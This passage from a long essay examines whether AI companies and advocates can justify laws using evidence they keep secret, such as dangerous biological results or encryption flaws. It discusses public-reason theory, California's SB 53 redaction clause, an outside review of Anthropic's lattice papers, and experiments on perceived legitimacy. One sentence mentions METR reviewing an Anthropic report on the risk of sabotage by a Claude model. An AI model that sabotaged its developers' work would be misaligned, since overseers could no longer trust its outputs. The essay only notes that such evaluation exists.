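Neither essay is about secret evidence, but the concern with anticipated harm applies to it. If a company has seen its models do something dangerous and keeps the results to itself, its staff will see a law that responds to those results as a reaction to something that has happened, while everyone else will see it as a precaution. By this standard the public may fairly demand a stronger justification than insiders think necessary. Kapoor and Narayanan also ask supporters of drastic measures to say where they would stop, and whether, for example, they would restrict the movement of researchers between countries. An advocate whose evidence is too dangerous to disclose can still answer in full, since stating the limits of a policy is not hazardous. Kapoor and Narayanan's own preferred measures, such as better screening of synthetic biology orders and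 stronger cyber defences for hospitals, help wherever the danger comes from, so a government could defend them without secret evidence about AI.

Molly Hickman replied to the original essay in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She worked at Metaculus, a forecasting platform, but was writing for herself. She argued that people make claims about the future whether or not they attach numbers to them, and that numbers are clearer than words such as "negligible", which readers interpret very differently. Forecasts are also useful for showing change. Between mid-December 2021 and late January 2022, Metaculus users raised their estimate of the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine from 34% to 45%. The estimate reached 70% on February 11, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on February 24.

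Most of this defends forecasting as a tool for governments, but a forecast can help an official think without giving citizens any reason to obey. Hickman's better point is that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and she asks by how much. Their essay has an answer of sorts, that the burden of evidence falls on whoever wants to limit freedom. Most liberals would agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the public justification principle does not itself explain what is wrong with coercion, so theorists usually combine it with a presumption in favour of liberty. The numbered argument also needs that presumption. Without it, showing that a restriction lacks justification would not show that people are better off without the restriction, and anyone who thinks AI might kill her can complain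 that leaving developers free exposes her to a danger she never accepted.

Setting the burden too high could also delay regulation. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that defenders of the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for better evidence as a way of delaying regulation. They conclude that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence about the risks. Delay is a particular problem for the numbered argument when the company facing regulation also holds the evidence. If undisclosed evidence can never support a restriction, the company can protect itself by disclosing nothing. A defender of the argument can reply that citizens may still support a law that compels disclosure, because the case for such a law can be made openly. That is a good reply as long as the evidence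 is safe to publish.

### Respect, trust and the correction of errors

How much an advocate has to disclose depends partly on why laws need public justification. If the reason is respect for citizens as people who can think for themselves, the demand is strict, and every citizen can make it. Larmore holds that a coercive principle should be as justifiable to the person who must obey it as it presumably is to those who impose it. An advocate with secret evidence was persuaded by that evidence, but she can offer other people only her assurance. Donahue imagines the extreme case, a speaker who argues that she is credible, that her law is good, and that people should therefore accept it. Her listeners may be right to believe her, but she has given them nothing they can use to judge the law for themselves. Showing the evidence to a panel of experts does not solve this, because she has still bypassed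 the citizens' judgement.

The advocate has a partial defence. Withholding reasons is most insulting when it implies that the listener is too stupid or prejudiced to deal with them. Someone who keeps a pathogen's genetic sequence secret from everyone doesn't imply this about any particular reader, and would happily show it to him if she could keep it from murderers. This removes the insult, but he still has to obey a law without being given the reasons for it.

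Basing public justification on trust between citizens leaves more room for secrecy. Some philosophers ground it in social trust or civic friendship, although both proposals have critics. In Andrew Lister's version, people who justify their laws to one another give an assurance that they will not impose on each other at the first opportunity. An appeal to secret evidence weakens that assurance, because anyone could make the same appeal for any law. But trust can survive some secrecy, as it does when the police conceal the date of a raid. It seems to need an honest admission that something is being withheld, a believable reason for withholding it, and some experience of earlier secrets that proved, once published, to have been worth keeping. An advocate can meet these conditions without publishing a dangerous finding now.

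Correcting errors is a less common foundation for public reason, but it is probably the most practical reason to want disclosure. It has some basis in the theory, since Gaus counted a reason as openly justified only if it would be "stable in the face of acute and sustained criticism". A withheld reason might be stable in this sense, but its holder has little basis for saying so if critics have never seen it.

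Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who at first supported strong secrecy norms in the field and later turned against them, has described how such norms go wrong. Someone who has an idea that seems powerful and dangerous does not publish it, so nobody tells her if it is wrong. Because she does not intend to pursue it, she may not search the literature either. Several times, Millidge learned the content of a supposedly dangerous idea and found that it had been public for years, with mixed evidence that it worked. Clever ideas in machine learning often fail when tried on a real system, and a person who avoids the experiment on safety grounds never finds out. Claiming to have a dangerous idea brings status, since it suggests that she is both brilliant and responsible, and nobody can refute the claim without seeing the idea. Leaders can also use undisclosed reasons to shield their decisions from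 challenge.

Millidge accepts secrecy when strong evidence shows that an idea would substantially advance AI capabilities and works on real systems at scale, the field does not already know it, and it has no particular value for safety. Showing ideas to a small circle of trusted insiders would help little, on this view, because the circle would soon have too much to read and most useful corrections come from outside it. Einstein, for example, was a patent clerk when he did some of his most important work, and would not have been in the circle.

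Millidge's account is one person's experience, and it doesn't count how often secret ideas turned out to be worthless. It also concerns research ideas, not evidence put before legislators. Status may be a weaker incentive for a company than commercial interest. A result from 150 hours of expert testing is much better supported than an idea that nobody has tried. Still, Millidge's complaint about old ideas fits what 1a3orn found in the biological evidence. In at least one experiment, steps that were all in published sources were treated as alarming.

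Cremer and Kemp worry about errors on a larger scale. Both worked at university institutes that study existential risk when they wrote *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021). They argue that judgements about which catastrophes matter most rest heavily on speculation, and so tend to reflect the preferences and biases of the few people who make them. They also warn that the response to a threat can itself be dangerous. Fear of nuclear war led the United States to build unprecedented secrecy into its military and intelligence services. They think this secrecy did little to stop the weapons from spreading but weakened democratic control over the people who had them.

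They propose putting recommendations about risk through deliberative assemblies and waiting for the approval of ordinary citizens, who will bear the consequences. They expect this to make decisions better as well as fairer. They rely on Lu Hong and Scott Page's finding that a diverse group of problem-solvers can do better than a group of individually abler people who think alike. They also cite Hélène Landemore's argument that inclusive democracies should make fewer mistakes in the long run than governments run by a wise few.

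Cremer and Kemp do not discuss what an assembly should do when the evidence is too dangerous to show its members. This is a serious problem for their view, because a diverse group does better only if its members can see what they are working on. Fifty people with different backgrounds who all hear the same one-line assurance will not contribute fifty perspectives on the evidence. One compromise is to have an assembly of ordinary people examine the evidence in private. Correcting errors takes capable and independent critics, but not every citizen has to be one. Such an assembly might catch most of the mistakes that publication would, although it would not satisfy anyone who wanted to be given the reasons herself.

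Expert evaluators already do something like this. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating research, and agreed with the company's conclusion but found the evidence presented for it inadequate. It then issued a second review covering changes it expected the company to make in the public version. A government that had accepted the report without such a review would have reached the same conclusion with worse support. METR (2026) also reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted text and assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with the company's stated reasons for them.

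### Whether citizens can assess what they have not seen

The weakest step in the numbered argument is the claim that citizens cannot assess a withheld ground. It depends on the inference that if nobody has disclosed a reason, nobody outside could judge it.

Speakers leave out most of their reasons most of the time, and nobody thinks this alone makes laws illegitimate. The usual view, as Donahue reconstructs it, allows the argument for a law to include reasons the speaker never stated, as long as she could sincerely offer them. Whether someone who holds a dangerous result could offer it depends on what "could" means, since she is able to read it out, and it might well persuade people, but she thinks doing so would be wrong. If mere ability is enough, withheld grounds count and the numbered argument fails. But then every secret counts, including one a firm keeps for profit, and little remains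 of the idea that citizens must be able to reach the reasons for their laws. The case of an official who leaves a study out of a speech is different, because citizens can ask for the study.

Theorists of public reason face the same choice when they decide how much to idealise citizens. They ask what people would accept with better information and reasoning, since a law should not fail because somebody has been misinformed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have typically preferred radical idealisation, which assumes the best possible information and reasoning. On that view, every idealised citizen already knows the withheld ground *W*. If *W* is true and decisive, the law is publicly justified, however few real people have seen *W*. The objection therefore fails on a common version of the theory it comes from.

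Treating citizens as knowing everything relevant answers the objection, but it also allows a law to be justified to them by facts they will never learn. Public justification then comes close to simple correctness, which it was supposed to go beyond. Nicholas Wolterstorff complained that a real person may have no reason to care what an idealised version of herself would recommend. Gaus and Kevin Vallier prefer a moderate idealisation that gives citizens adequate information. This most naturally means roughly what they could learn with reasonable effort. The objection is much stronger on that view, because citizens cannot learn what is in a company's sealed files however hard they try.

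Assuming full information helps an advocate less than it seems to, because the idealised citizen would know both *W* and whatever counts against it, such as the result of a comparison the company never ran. An outsider who has seen neither cannot tell whether the law is justified, and the advocate may not be able to tell either. Rawls's own test concerns the speaker as well as the law. He held that exercising political power is proper only when we sincerely believe that others may reasonably accept "the reasons we offer" for it, and a withheld reason has not been offered.

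Theorists who let citizens accept a law for different reasons do not escape the problem, because each citizen still needs a sufficient reason of her own. The encyclopedia compares a law of that kind to a trade of apples for bananas, in which each party has a reason to trade but neither needs to know the other's. An advocate's secret reason therefore does not matter to a citizen who already has a sufficient reason for the law, but it does not give a reason to a citizen who has none.

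The claim that citizens cannot assess a withheld ground is also too absolute, because people can check some things about evidence they have not seen. In an example from Hickman, someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million but would raise it to one in a thousand if AI were used in a cyberattack that shut down the American power grid for a day. This person gives such an attack a 1% chance. These estimates are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already amounts to one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. A reader can find the mistake without knowing the reasons behind the numbers. Similarly, an advocate who publishes her estimates, her test design and the results that would change her mind lets people catch some errors while withholding the dangerous material.

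Citizens can sometimes assess enough of a withheld ground to get a sufficient reason from it, but not always. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed enough about the encryption flaws to give people a fair reason to think the flaws are real. But people can learn very little from these disclosures about how soon an attacker could find and use the same flaws, which they would need to know to judge a compulsory deadline.

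## The view that secrecy can itself be justified in public

People who cannot examine a piece of evidence may still be able to examine the decision to withhold it. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson base their defence of government secrecy on this distinction. Their *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996) and Thompson's essay *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) argue that a secret is acceptable if officials publicly defend the decision to keep it and leave that decision open to review. Thompson calls this second-order publicity about first-order secrecy, because the public can debate whether the secret should be kept without knowing its content.

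Thompson was trying to resolve a conflict within democracy. Citizens need to know what officials are doing to hold them to account, but some policies that citizens want would fail if they were made public. A tax authority that published its method for choosing whom to audit would show people how to avoid an audit. Thompson thought that citizens might well consent to such policies if given the chance, and that some of the best reasons for secrecy rest on the same democratic values as the reasons against it.

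Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, accepts this last claim but thinks that Thompson did not quite establish it. Thompson argues against secrecy on grounds of accountability and for it on grounds of necessity and second-order publicity, so it is not obvious which values the two arguments share. Mokrosinska instead links the right to know and state secrecy through legislation. People who agree that there is a right to know about government disagree over whether it covers surveillance programmes, diplomatic cables or office holders' medical records. A democracy has to settle such disputes by law, and a freedom of information act that opens some files leaves others closed, so the same decision creates both the right and the permitted secrecy. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld a Belgrade organisation's claim to classified information held by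 the Serbian intelligence agency. Serbia's information commissioner had already ordered the agency to release it, and the court treated the agency's refusal as a violation of the organisation's rights.

This argument applies to secrets kept under a law. It is less reassuring when the government that keeps the secret also controls the legislation, and it does not justify secrecy by an AI company that has decided for itself what to publish. Such a company could claim the permission Mokrosinska describes only if a legislature had specified which findings it may withhold.

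### Why only shallow secrets qualify

Officials cannot defend keeping a secret, or let the public question it, unless people know the secret exists. Gutmann and Thompson's condition therefore rules out deep secrets. A campaigner who presents the public arguments for a pause as the whole case violates this condition, even if the hidden evidence is excellent or events later prove the campaigner right.

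Pozen observed that a secret can be shallow under a general description and deep under a specific one. Before the rumours of late November 2026, anybody could have guessed that AI companies were withholding some dangerous findings, and a legislature could have openly debated whether to allow this. But the public could not have challenged a decision to withhold the encryption flaws, because it did not know about them.

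The purpose of Thompson's condition suggests that people should know enough to contest the particular decision. Requiring only a general admission of secrecy would make the condition almost empty, while requiring a notice for every secret would be unworkable and would expose some secrets that deserve protection. How much people need to know depends on what the holder is doing with the secret. A laboratory that withholds a dangerous result and asks nothing of anyone can rely on a general policy about such results. If it cites the result in support of a law, it should admit that the case for that law rests partly on something it is withholding.

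Secrecy is harder to justify in public when stating the reason for it is dangerous. Someone who explains that her evidence would help people contaminate a water supply has told attackers where to look. If she withholds that explanation too, the public cannot assess either the evidence or the reason for keeping it secret. As a partial solution, Stirnimann proposes in *The Publicity Principle and State Secrecy* that the holder of a secret should give public reasons for keeping it and also answer for the decision to at least "another pair of eyes" with no ties to the authority concealing it. This reviewer can hear reasons that are too dangerous to publish, but the public must then rely on the reviewer's judgement, so that part of the defence is no longer public.

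### Assessment after the fact

In *Liberty, Secrecy, and the Right of Assessment*, Santoro and Kumar (2024) argue that having a right entitles you to as much of the available knowledge as possible about anything that may stop you from enjoying it. A right to private correspondence is not worth much if you cannot find out that somebody is reading your letters. Because governments keep secrets, people will not always have this knowledge when they need it. They therefore propose a right of assessment, under which secret interference is legitimate when the people whose rights it affects can assess the circumstances afterwards, and the government owes those people a justification.

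Santoro and Kumar argue against legal scholars such as Richard Posner, who would balance liberty against security in an emergency. They object that this approach gives wide discretion to the executive, which has the secret information. An AI company that asks for a restriction because of its own unpublished tests is in a similar position, since it holds the evidence on one side of the balance and asks everyone else to agree with the result.

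Santoro and Kumar write about intelligence agencies and fundamental rights, so their view does not apply straightforwardly to AI policy. If the law forbids a programmer to publish model weights, the programmer might well claim that it interferes with free expression, and could demand the reasons for it. It is less clear that a company loses a fundamental right if it has to wait 90 days before using a new model. The duty to justify a restriction also falls on the government that enforces it, even when a company supplied the evidence. The government would therefore need to obtain that evidence from the company at the start, along with the power to release it later.

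Later assessment also works only if the danger passes. Once people have replaced a flawed encryption method, publishing the flaw does much less harm, although messages that an adversary recorded earlier remain exposed. A technique for making a virus more contagious could stay dangerous for decades. People subject to a law based on that technique might never be able to assess the law, or might have to rely on a judge or inspector who is allowed to see the evidence, which is much less than Santoro and Kumar promise them.

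### A list of disclosures

None of these writers says what an AI company should publish when it calls for a law on undisclosed grounds, but their conditions imply a fairly definite list. An advocate would have to disclose:

1. that she is withholding something;
2. what kind of hazard its publication would create;
3. which step of her argument it supports;
4. who has checked it, and what interests they have;
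5. when somebody will review the decision to withhold it;
6. what would change her conclusion.

An advocate can often describe the kind of hazard without revealing the dangerous details. For example, they can say that some results would help someone obtain a dangerous virus without naming the virus. Stating the kind of hazard also lets people distinguish danger to the public from danger to the company's profits.

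It is useful for an advocate to say which premise depends on secret evidence, because citizens can then judge the others. Often only one premise depends on it, as in the argument against releasing model weights. If citizens find another premise false, the secret no longer matters. An advocate who says only that there is more she cannot reveal can use the same secret to defend any weak point in her argument.

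Stirnimann's proposal implies outside checking, but naming the checker is not enough. The checker may depend on the company for work, or may be an official whose department would gain powers under the proposed law. Such people can still be right, and are sometimes the only ones with the necessary skill, but citizens need to know about these interests to decide how much to trust the check.

The need for a review date follows from the right of assessment. Without a date, secrecy meant to be temporary can last for years because nobody is responsible for ending it. The advocate should also say what would change her mind, so that a reviewer has a standard to apply and outsiders can notice if she quietly changes that standard. The critic 1a3orn asked for something similar from organisations that cite secret evidence about biological weapons.

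Most of these disclosures are usually safe, but an attacker may learn where to look from the kind of hazard or the step it supports. An advocate who cannot safely publish one of those two could give it to the reviewer alone and say publicly that she has done so.

### California's redaction clause

The California Legislature wrote part of this view into law in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, and a transparency report whenever they release a new frontier model. In the report, a developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If it does, it must describe the "character and justification" of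 the redaction in the published version and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Readers of the published document should therefore learn that something is missing, roughly what it is, and whether the developer left it out for public safety or business reasons. The position of the gap may also show which claim the missing text supports. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, so a developer that lies about a redaction may face a penalty. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. That is a small amount for a company with annual revenue above $500 million, the threshold for a large developer.

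The clause is weaker on checking and review. It does not make anyone responsible for deciding whether a redaction was necessary, or set a date for lifting it. Keeping the text for five years allows later assessment but does not require it. METR assessed the redactions in one of Anthropic's risk reports, but the clause does not require developers to allow this. A developer has to describe a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", which raises the difficulty about dangerous reasons again. A developer who thinks the reason for a redaction is itself hazardous may withhold it, and the clause does not require the developer to give it to an independent reviewer.

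A developer can also avoid the clause by never writing the sensitive passage. Sweden has had this problem with its openness rules, which date from the eighteenth century. *Open Procedures and public legitimacy* (de Fine Licht and Naurin 2010) describes how Swedish officials, knowing that their papers would eventually become public, got used to settling matters orally. One critic said that the rules gave Swedes the right to examine empty cabinets. In 1994, a commission investigating Sweden's secret cooperation with NATO during the Cold War had to go to London for some of the most important documents because they were not in the Stockholm archives. SB 53 limits what a developer can leave out by requiring summaries of risk assessments and their results, but those summaries can be short.

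SB 53 treats models that a company uses only internally differently. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from such use, by default every three months. The office must restrict access to staff who need to know, and the public cannot obtain the summaries under the state's records law. According to the California Assembly's analysis, earlier versions of the bill would have made these assessments public. These assessments probably matter most to the current debate, since the models that alarmed staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were internal.

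California's legislature had to defend the secrecy in SB 53 publicly. The state constitution requires any statute that limits access to official records to include findings on what interest the limit protects and why that interest needs protection, and SB 53 includes them. This is almost exactly what Thompson means by second-order publicity, although the findings justify a whole category of secrets, and citizens still have no way to contest a particular one.

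### The review of Anthropic's lattice papers

Cryptographers tried a different form of outside checking in November 2026 with the Cryptography Incident Review Group. Its 21 members advise on how to disclose a break in an encryption system, tell the people affected, and prepare for the next one. Most work at universities, and a few list companies such as IBM, Duality Technologies and the venture capital firm a16z, but all serve in a personal capacity. Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that Steve Weis, a security researcher at Anthropic, announced the group and then clarified that it was independent of the company. At its launch, the group had not explained how it would choose cases or publish findings, or whether it had any formal authority.

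On November 16, Anthropic showed several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group a set of mathematical results about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some lattice problems seem to be hard even for quantum computers, so cryptographers have built post-quantum encryption on them. The group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out on November 30, the same day Anthropic published its papers on the results.

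The most prominent result was a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices, the type that underlies several of NIST's post-quantum standards. Such a lattice has *k* components of size *n*. Leaving aside minor factors, the attack takes *n*^(poly(*k*) · log *n*) steps, where poly(*k*) is a polynomial in *k*. If *k* stays fixed and *n* grows, the number of steps is quasi-polynomial, so it grows far more slowly than the exponential rate designers hope for. But NIST's two main lattice standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, keep *n* at 256 and gain security by increasing *k*. The group estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of these standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are already infeasible.

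The group therefore recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, using the highest security level each application can support, and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. It thought people would probably improve the attack soon, and that what mattered was whether the improvements would make it easier to break the systems people actually use. A network manager could learn from this what the danger was, how serious it currently was, and what kind of development would make it worse.

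Some of the checkers specialise in lattice cryptography, so they are the right people to ask but also have a professional stake in its survival. The statement omits the names of the members who received the results on November 16. Both problems matter less now that the papers are no longer secret. The public had to depend on the group for two weeks at most, and any competent cryptographer can now check both the papers and the group's assessment of them.

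One part of the assessment still rests on Anthropic's word. The company said it had found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. The group took this, along with some of the theoretical results, as meaningful evidence that mainstream unstructured systems are secure. But a failed search is evidence only if it was thorough, and the papers do not establish whether this one was. The group seems to have recognized the problem, since it asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. Companies could usually publish this information safely, and it would help outsiders judge both alarming and reassuring claims.

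The days before publication went less well. The group's website listed a forthcoming statement without giving its subject, so people knew there was a secret but not what it concerned, and some speculated online that AI had broken widely used encryption. Otto reports a rumour about a fast method for factoring large numbers, which could expose messages protected by RSA, a common encryption system. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase felt it necessary to announce that it had seen no specific information about an immediate threat. The government's warning on December 2 showed that the rumours of an important discovery had some basis, but the forthcoming statement was about something else.

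### Grading the December 2026 warning

The group's statement did not cover the flaws behind the government's warning, which are unrelated to the lattice papers. The two cases are useful to compare because the same company handled both within a few days, and the public got much less information in the second.

| Disclosure | What the public had by December 5 |
|---|---|
| That something is withheld | Yes |
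| The kind of hazard | Mostly: mathematical flaws in some current encryption, but not which systems they affect |
| The step it supports | Partly: the need to replace encryption sooner, but not how much sooner |
| Who has checked it, and their interests | The companies named no outside reviewer |
| When somebody will review the secrecy | No date |
| What would change the conclusion | Nothing stated |

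The warning does well where a network manager most needs help, but it is weak on independent checking. Two competing companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, found weaknesses separately, but this is strong corroboration only if they found the same ones. Both have mixed interests, since the news advertises what their unreleased models can do but also commits them to an expensive migration of their own systems. They reported the findings to the US government, but its cryptographic experts also have a stake, because the NSA breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting America's.

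The companies could perhaps have asked the Cryptography Incident Review Group to examine the flaws. The lattice review shows that outside experts can study a difficult result within two weeks. But a leak of the lattice attack would have done little damage, since nobody can carry it out. A flaw in encryption that people use every day is more dangerous, and each additional reviewer makes a leak more likely. Even the reviewers' names could reveal something about the flaw, because a panel of factoring experts would suggest that the problem was factoring. The companies could reduce these risks by choosing two or three people from a group with varied specialities and announcing only that some of its members had confirmed the result. That would disclose less than the list calls for, but more than the companies have disclosed so far.

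The missing review date would be easier to supply. People may wait nine years for an explanation if the methods must stay secret until federal agencies reach their 2035 deadline, but the wait might be much shorter if the methods can be published once the most important systems are safe. The companies could say which they intend without helping an attacker.

Anthropic and OpenAI also say in their joint statement that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. A claim to have broken one also earns trust by surviving scrutiny, but outside mathematicians have not been able to check the withheld results for mistakes. The companies have not said what they would do if somebody with access failed to reproduce the results. The warning was only three days old on December 5, so some of these gaps may reflect haste, and later statements could fill them.

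### Experiments on perceived legitimacy

Defenders of this view sometimes hope that an honest explanation will also make people more willing to accept a decision made in private. That hope concerns perceived legitimacy, which, unlike moral legitimacy, depends on what people believe. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" in this sociological sense and argues that opaque AI systems lack it even when they work well. Where nobody can explain each decision, Abiri recommends substitutes such as stable published principles and a way to have decisions reconsidered.

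Jenny de Fine Licht, Daniel Naurin and colleagues tested whether explanations can take the place of openness, in an experiment that they published in the journal *Governance* in 2014. An earlier draft by de Fine Licht and Naurin describes the design. Upper secondary students read about a school conference at which representatives of students and teachers met the principal to decide on rules about mobile phones in class and formal complaints against teachers. The researchers randomly gave each student one of five versions:

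- The conference met behind closed doors and announced only its decisions.
- It met behind closed doors, but the representatives explained their reasons afterwards.
- It gave reasons, and students could watch the discussion by web camera.
- It gave reasons and had a camera, and the students read an extract in which the representatives argued politely about the common good and were ready to change their minds.
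- It gave reasons and had a camera, but the extract showed the representatives making demands and threats.

The students then rated how fair the procedure had been. They rated the closed meeting without reasons significantly lower than each of the other four. They rated the meeting with the polite discussion significantly higher than the closed meeting with reasons and the meeting with a camera but no extract. Ratings for the closed meeting with reasons, the meeting with a camera but no extract, and the meeting with threats did not differ significantly. So explaining a decision afterwards helped about as much as letting people watch, unless they saw the polite discussion.

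In another of de Fine Licht's experiments, adults read newspaper articles about a decision to stop public funding of in vitro fertilisation and spend the money on psychiatric care for adolescents. The articles varied in whether doctors or politicians had made the decision, and whether they had consulted a citizens' panel. More information about the process seemed to reduce trust in health care institutions, and the group that learned only of the decision responded most favourably. De Fine Licht and Naurin suggest that people would rather not think about trading lives against money.

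De Fine Licht's dissertation, *Magic Wand or Pandora's Box?* (2014), concludes from five experiments that giving people justifications can raise perceived legitimacy as much as fuller openness does, or more. It also finds that openness can reduce perceived legitimacy, most notably in decisions about life and death. Business of Government (2014) summarises one of the experiments, which had more than 1,000 participants and found that the effects of transparency differed between policy areas. *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision‐making* reviews later studies and finds mixed results for openness about process and better results for explaining a policy's rationale. But *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors* reports a survey experiment in Germany, prompted by the controversy over trade agreements, in which secret negotiations reduced support for the resulting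 policy.

Procedure may matter less than any of these studies suggest. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2019) found that whether people accept a decision depends far more on whether they like the outcome than on anything else. Someone who already wants AI companies to slow down will probably forgive much more secrecy on their part than someone who builds open models for a living.

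These experiments give less support to second-order publicity than they first appear to. In the school experiment, the closed meeting kept its discussion private but told students the reasons for the rules. An AI company that withholds its ground for a policy instead gives a reason for its silence. None of the five versions had representatives say that they had good grounds for the phone rule, that revealing them would be dangerous, and that a qualified person had reviewed them. The closest version may be the meeting where representatives gave no reasons, which students liked least.

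The source of an explanation may matter too. De Fine Licht and Naurin distinguish information that decision makers release themselves from information that reporters or whistleblowers reveal. People who suspect the decision makers can dismiss an official explanation as empty talk. Accounts from reporters or whistleblowers are harder to dismiss, but less likely to be flattering. A company that writes its own description of a redaction controls what people learn. An independent reviewer who can publish disagreement is closer to a whistleblower, and is more useful to a sceptical reader because the reviewer's account is harder to dismiss.

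### What citizens still cannot assess

Even if an advocate makes all six disclosures, a strict critic such as Larmore or Nagel could still object that they only help citizens judge whether the secrecy is reasonable, when she needs to justify the law that binds them. In Quong's terms, citizens would know why the witness will not testify in public, but they would not have heard the testimony. A shop owner, for example, may agree that nobody should publish a method for breaking encryption and still be unable to tell whether the danger is great enough to make every business replace its systems by 2027.

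Some of the disclosures bear on the law itself. A result is more likely to be true if capable reviewers with no stake in the matter have confirmed it, or if the advocate is willing to say what would prove her wrong. But citizens can rely on this evidence only if they trust the reviewers and the advocate. Explaining the secrecy does not show whether such trust can give a citizen a sufficient reason to accept the law.

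The critic can also object that citizens may be unable to fully assess the case for secrecy. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so an outsider who cannot judge whether a result is correct cannot fully judge whether it should be secret. The advocate can fairly reply that a reasonable chance of serious harm can justify a delay, but this argument weakens the longer she waits without letting anyone check the result.

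Defenders of Thompson's view might answer that citizens routinely accept similar arrangements. The police can obtain a search warrant with evidence that the suspect has not seen. A judge reviews the evidence in private, and the suspect can usually challenge it later. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* revisits Thompson's argument using the more general idea that political authority is content-independent, meaning that a valid order binds people because of who gave it and not because of its merits. If that is right, people may sometimes have to obey an order without knowing what justified it.

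The secret evidence behind a warrant concerns one application of a law that everyone can read, and the reasons for having warrants are public. The closest equivalent in AI policy would be an openly debated statute that let a regulator briefly delay a particular model on confidential evidence, subject to a judge's approval and later disclosure. Citizens could assess that statute in full. By contrast, a permanent ban on open models, or a compulsory date for replacing encryption, is itself the general law. If nobody can defend its severity or its date without the secret evidence, citizens have no public rule to assess.

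## The view that a trustworthy speaker is enough

Citizens have to take an advocate's word for whatever part of a secret she withholds, however much she discloses. Most theorists of public reason think that a law cannot rest on somebody's word. Donahue argues in *The Dark Knowledge Problem* that laws often do, and that this need not disrespect anyone as long as the speaker has an adequate moral character. The paper is about ordinary scientific advice, so applying it to hazardous AI research takes some inference.

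### Public justifications as arguments

On the standard assumption, a speaker's reason for a law counts towards public justification only if one could, in principle, write out her case as an argument whose premises and steps the listener would accept. That argument must be mostly free of what Donahue calls testifier-centred premises, which the listener has no sufficient reason to accept other than the speaker's credibility.

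Theorists disagree about how many such premises to allow. Larmore and Nagel seem to allow none. Others would allow a premise if the relevant experts agree on it, and some of these theorists also require that citizens agree to defer to those experts and can find out how they reached their consensus. Even the more permissive views give little support to an AI company that relies on unpublished test results, because outside experts cannot agree about results that only the company's staff have seen.

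The assumption is meant to exclude cases like this one. Addison uses a dowsing rod to decide where to drill a publicly funded well, but tells Brianna that the decision rests on sound science. Brianna reasonably believes this. Addison still has not given Brianna a public justification, because the decision was really based on dowsing, which she thinks is hocus-pocus.

### The hydrologist and the well

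In Donahue's main example, Cecilia, an honest government hydrologist, tells Brianna, who runs a bed and breakfast in the country, that the best place for a well is on Brianna's land. Drilling there may reduce Brianna's income and her enjoyment of the property, but she agrees because she has looked into government scientists' claims before and found nothing wrong with them. Cecilia does not mention that she relied on computer simulations. Brianna learned at school that science requires experiments, and she thinks simulations may suggest hypotheses but cannot establish specific facts when a lot is at stake. She is wrong, but she could find textbooks and philosophers of science that seem to support her, and her work gives her no reason to look further. She is unlikely to find out about the simulations, since she and Cecilia can only exchange emails through a government website.

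Brianna knows where the water is, because a reliable expert with a sound method has told her. But if she learned what the method was, she would rationally stop believing it. Donahue calls this dark knowledge. A person *S* has dark knowledge that *p* when:

1. *S* knows that *p*;
2. *S*'s current rational beliefs would defeat her justification for believing *p* if she learned the relevant reasons and processes behind her belief;
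3. *S* could not easily have learned them.

Dark knowledge is probably common, since speakers have to simplify. Rules on tobacco may draw on economics, epidemiology and neurobiology, and nobody can explain all of that to everyone. When scientists call something "very likely", they may mean a probability above 90%, but lay readers often take them to mean about 70%. If a justification has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing dark knowledge in each listener, a government that addresses 100 million people will produce it in about 100,000 of them. Giving people more information would not solve this. Donahue, citing the 2020 paper *Public Justification and the Veil of Testimony*, points out that many citizens are too busy to use it.

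A defender of the standard assumption could deny that Cecilia has publicly justified the well. Donahue replies that this would make public justification unattainable. We should be able to satisfy a political theory's principles in the best circumstances we can realistically foresee, in which everyone is reasonable and lives up to her own moral standards. Dark knowledge would be common even then, because it comes from complicated evidence and limited time, which are also among the reasons reasonable people disagree. Imagining a Brianna with more time and a better education would remove the dark knowledge, but it would also remove much of the disagreement that public justification is supposed to deal with.

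Donahue also argues that Cecilia achieves what the standard assumption was meant to achieve. Cecilia explains most of her case in terms that Brianna can accept, so she is not just saying "trust me". She does not exploit Brianna's ignorance, because she sincerely believes that all reasonable people would accept her reasons, and she would drop the plan if she learned otherwise. Brianna's agreement is stable, since Brianna is unlikely to learn anything that would change her mind.

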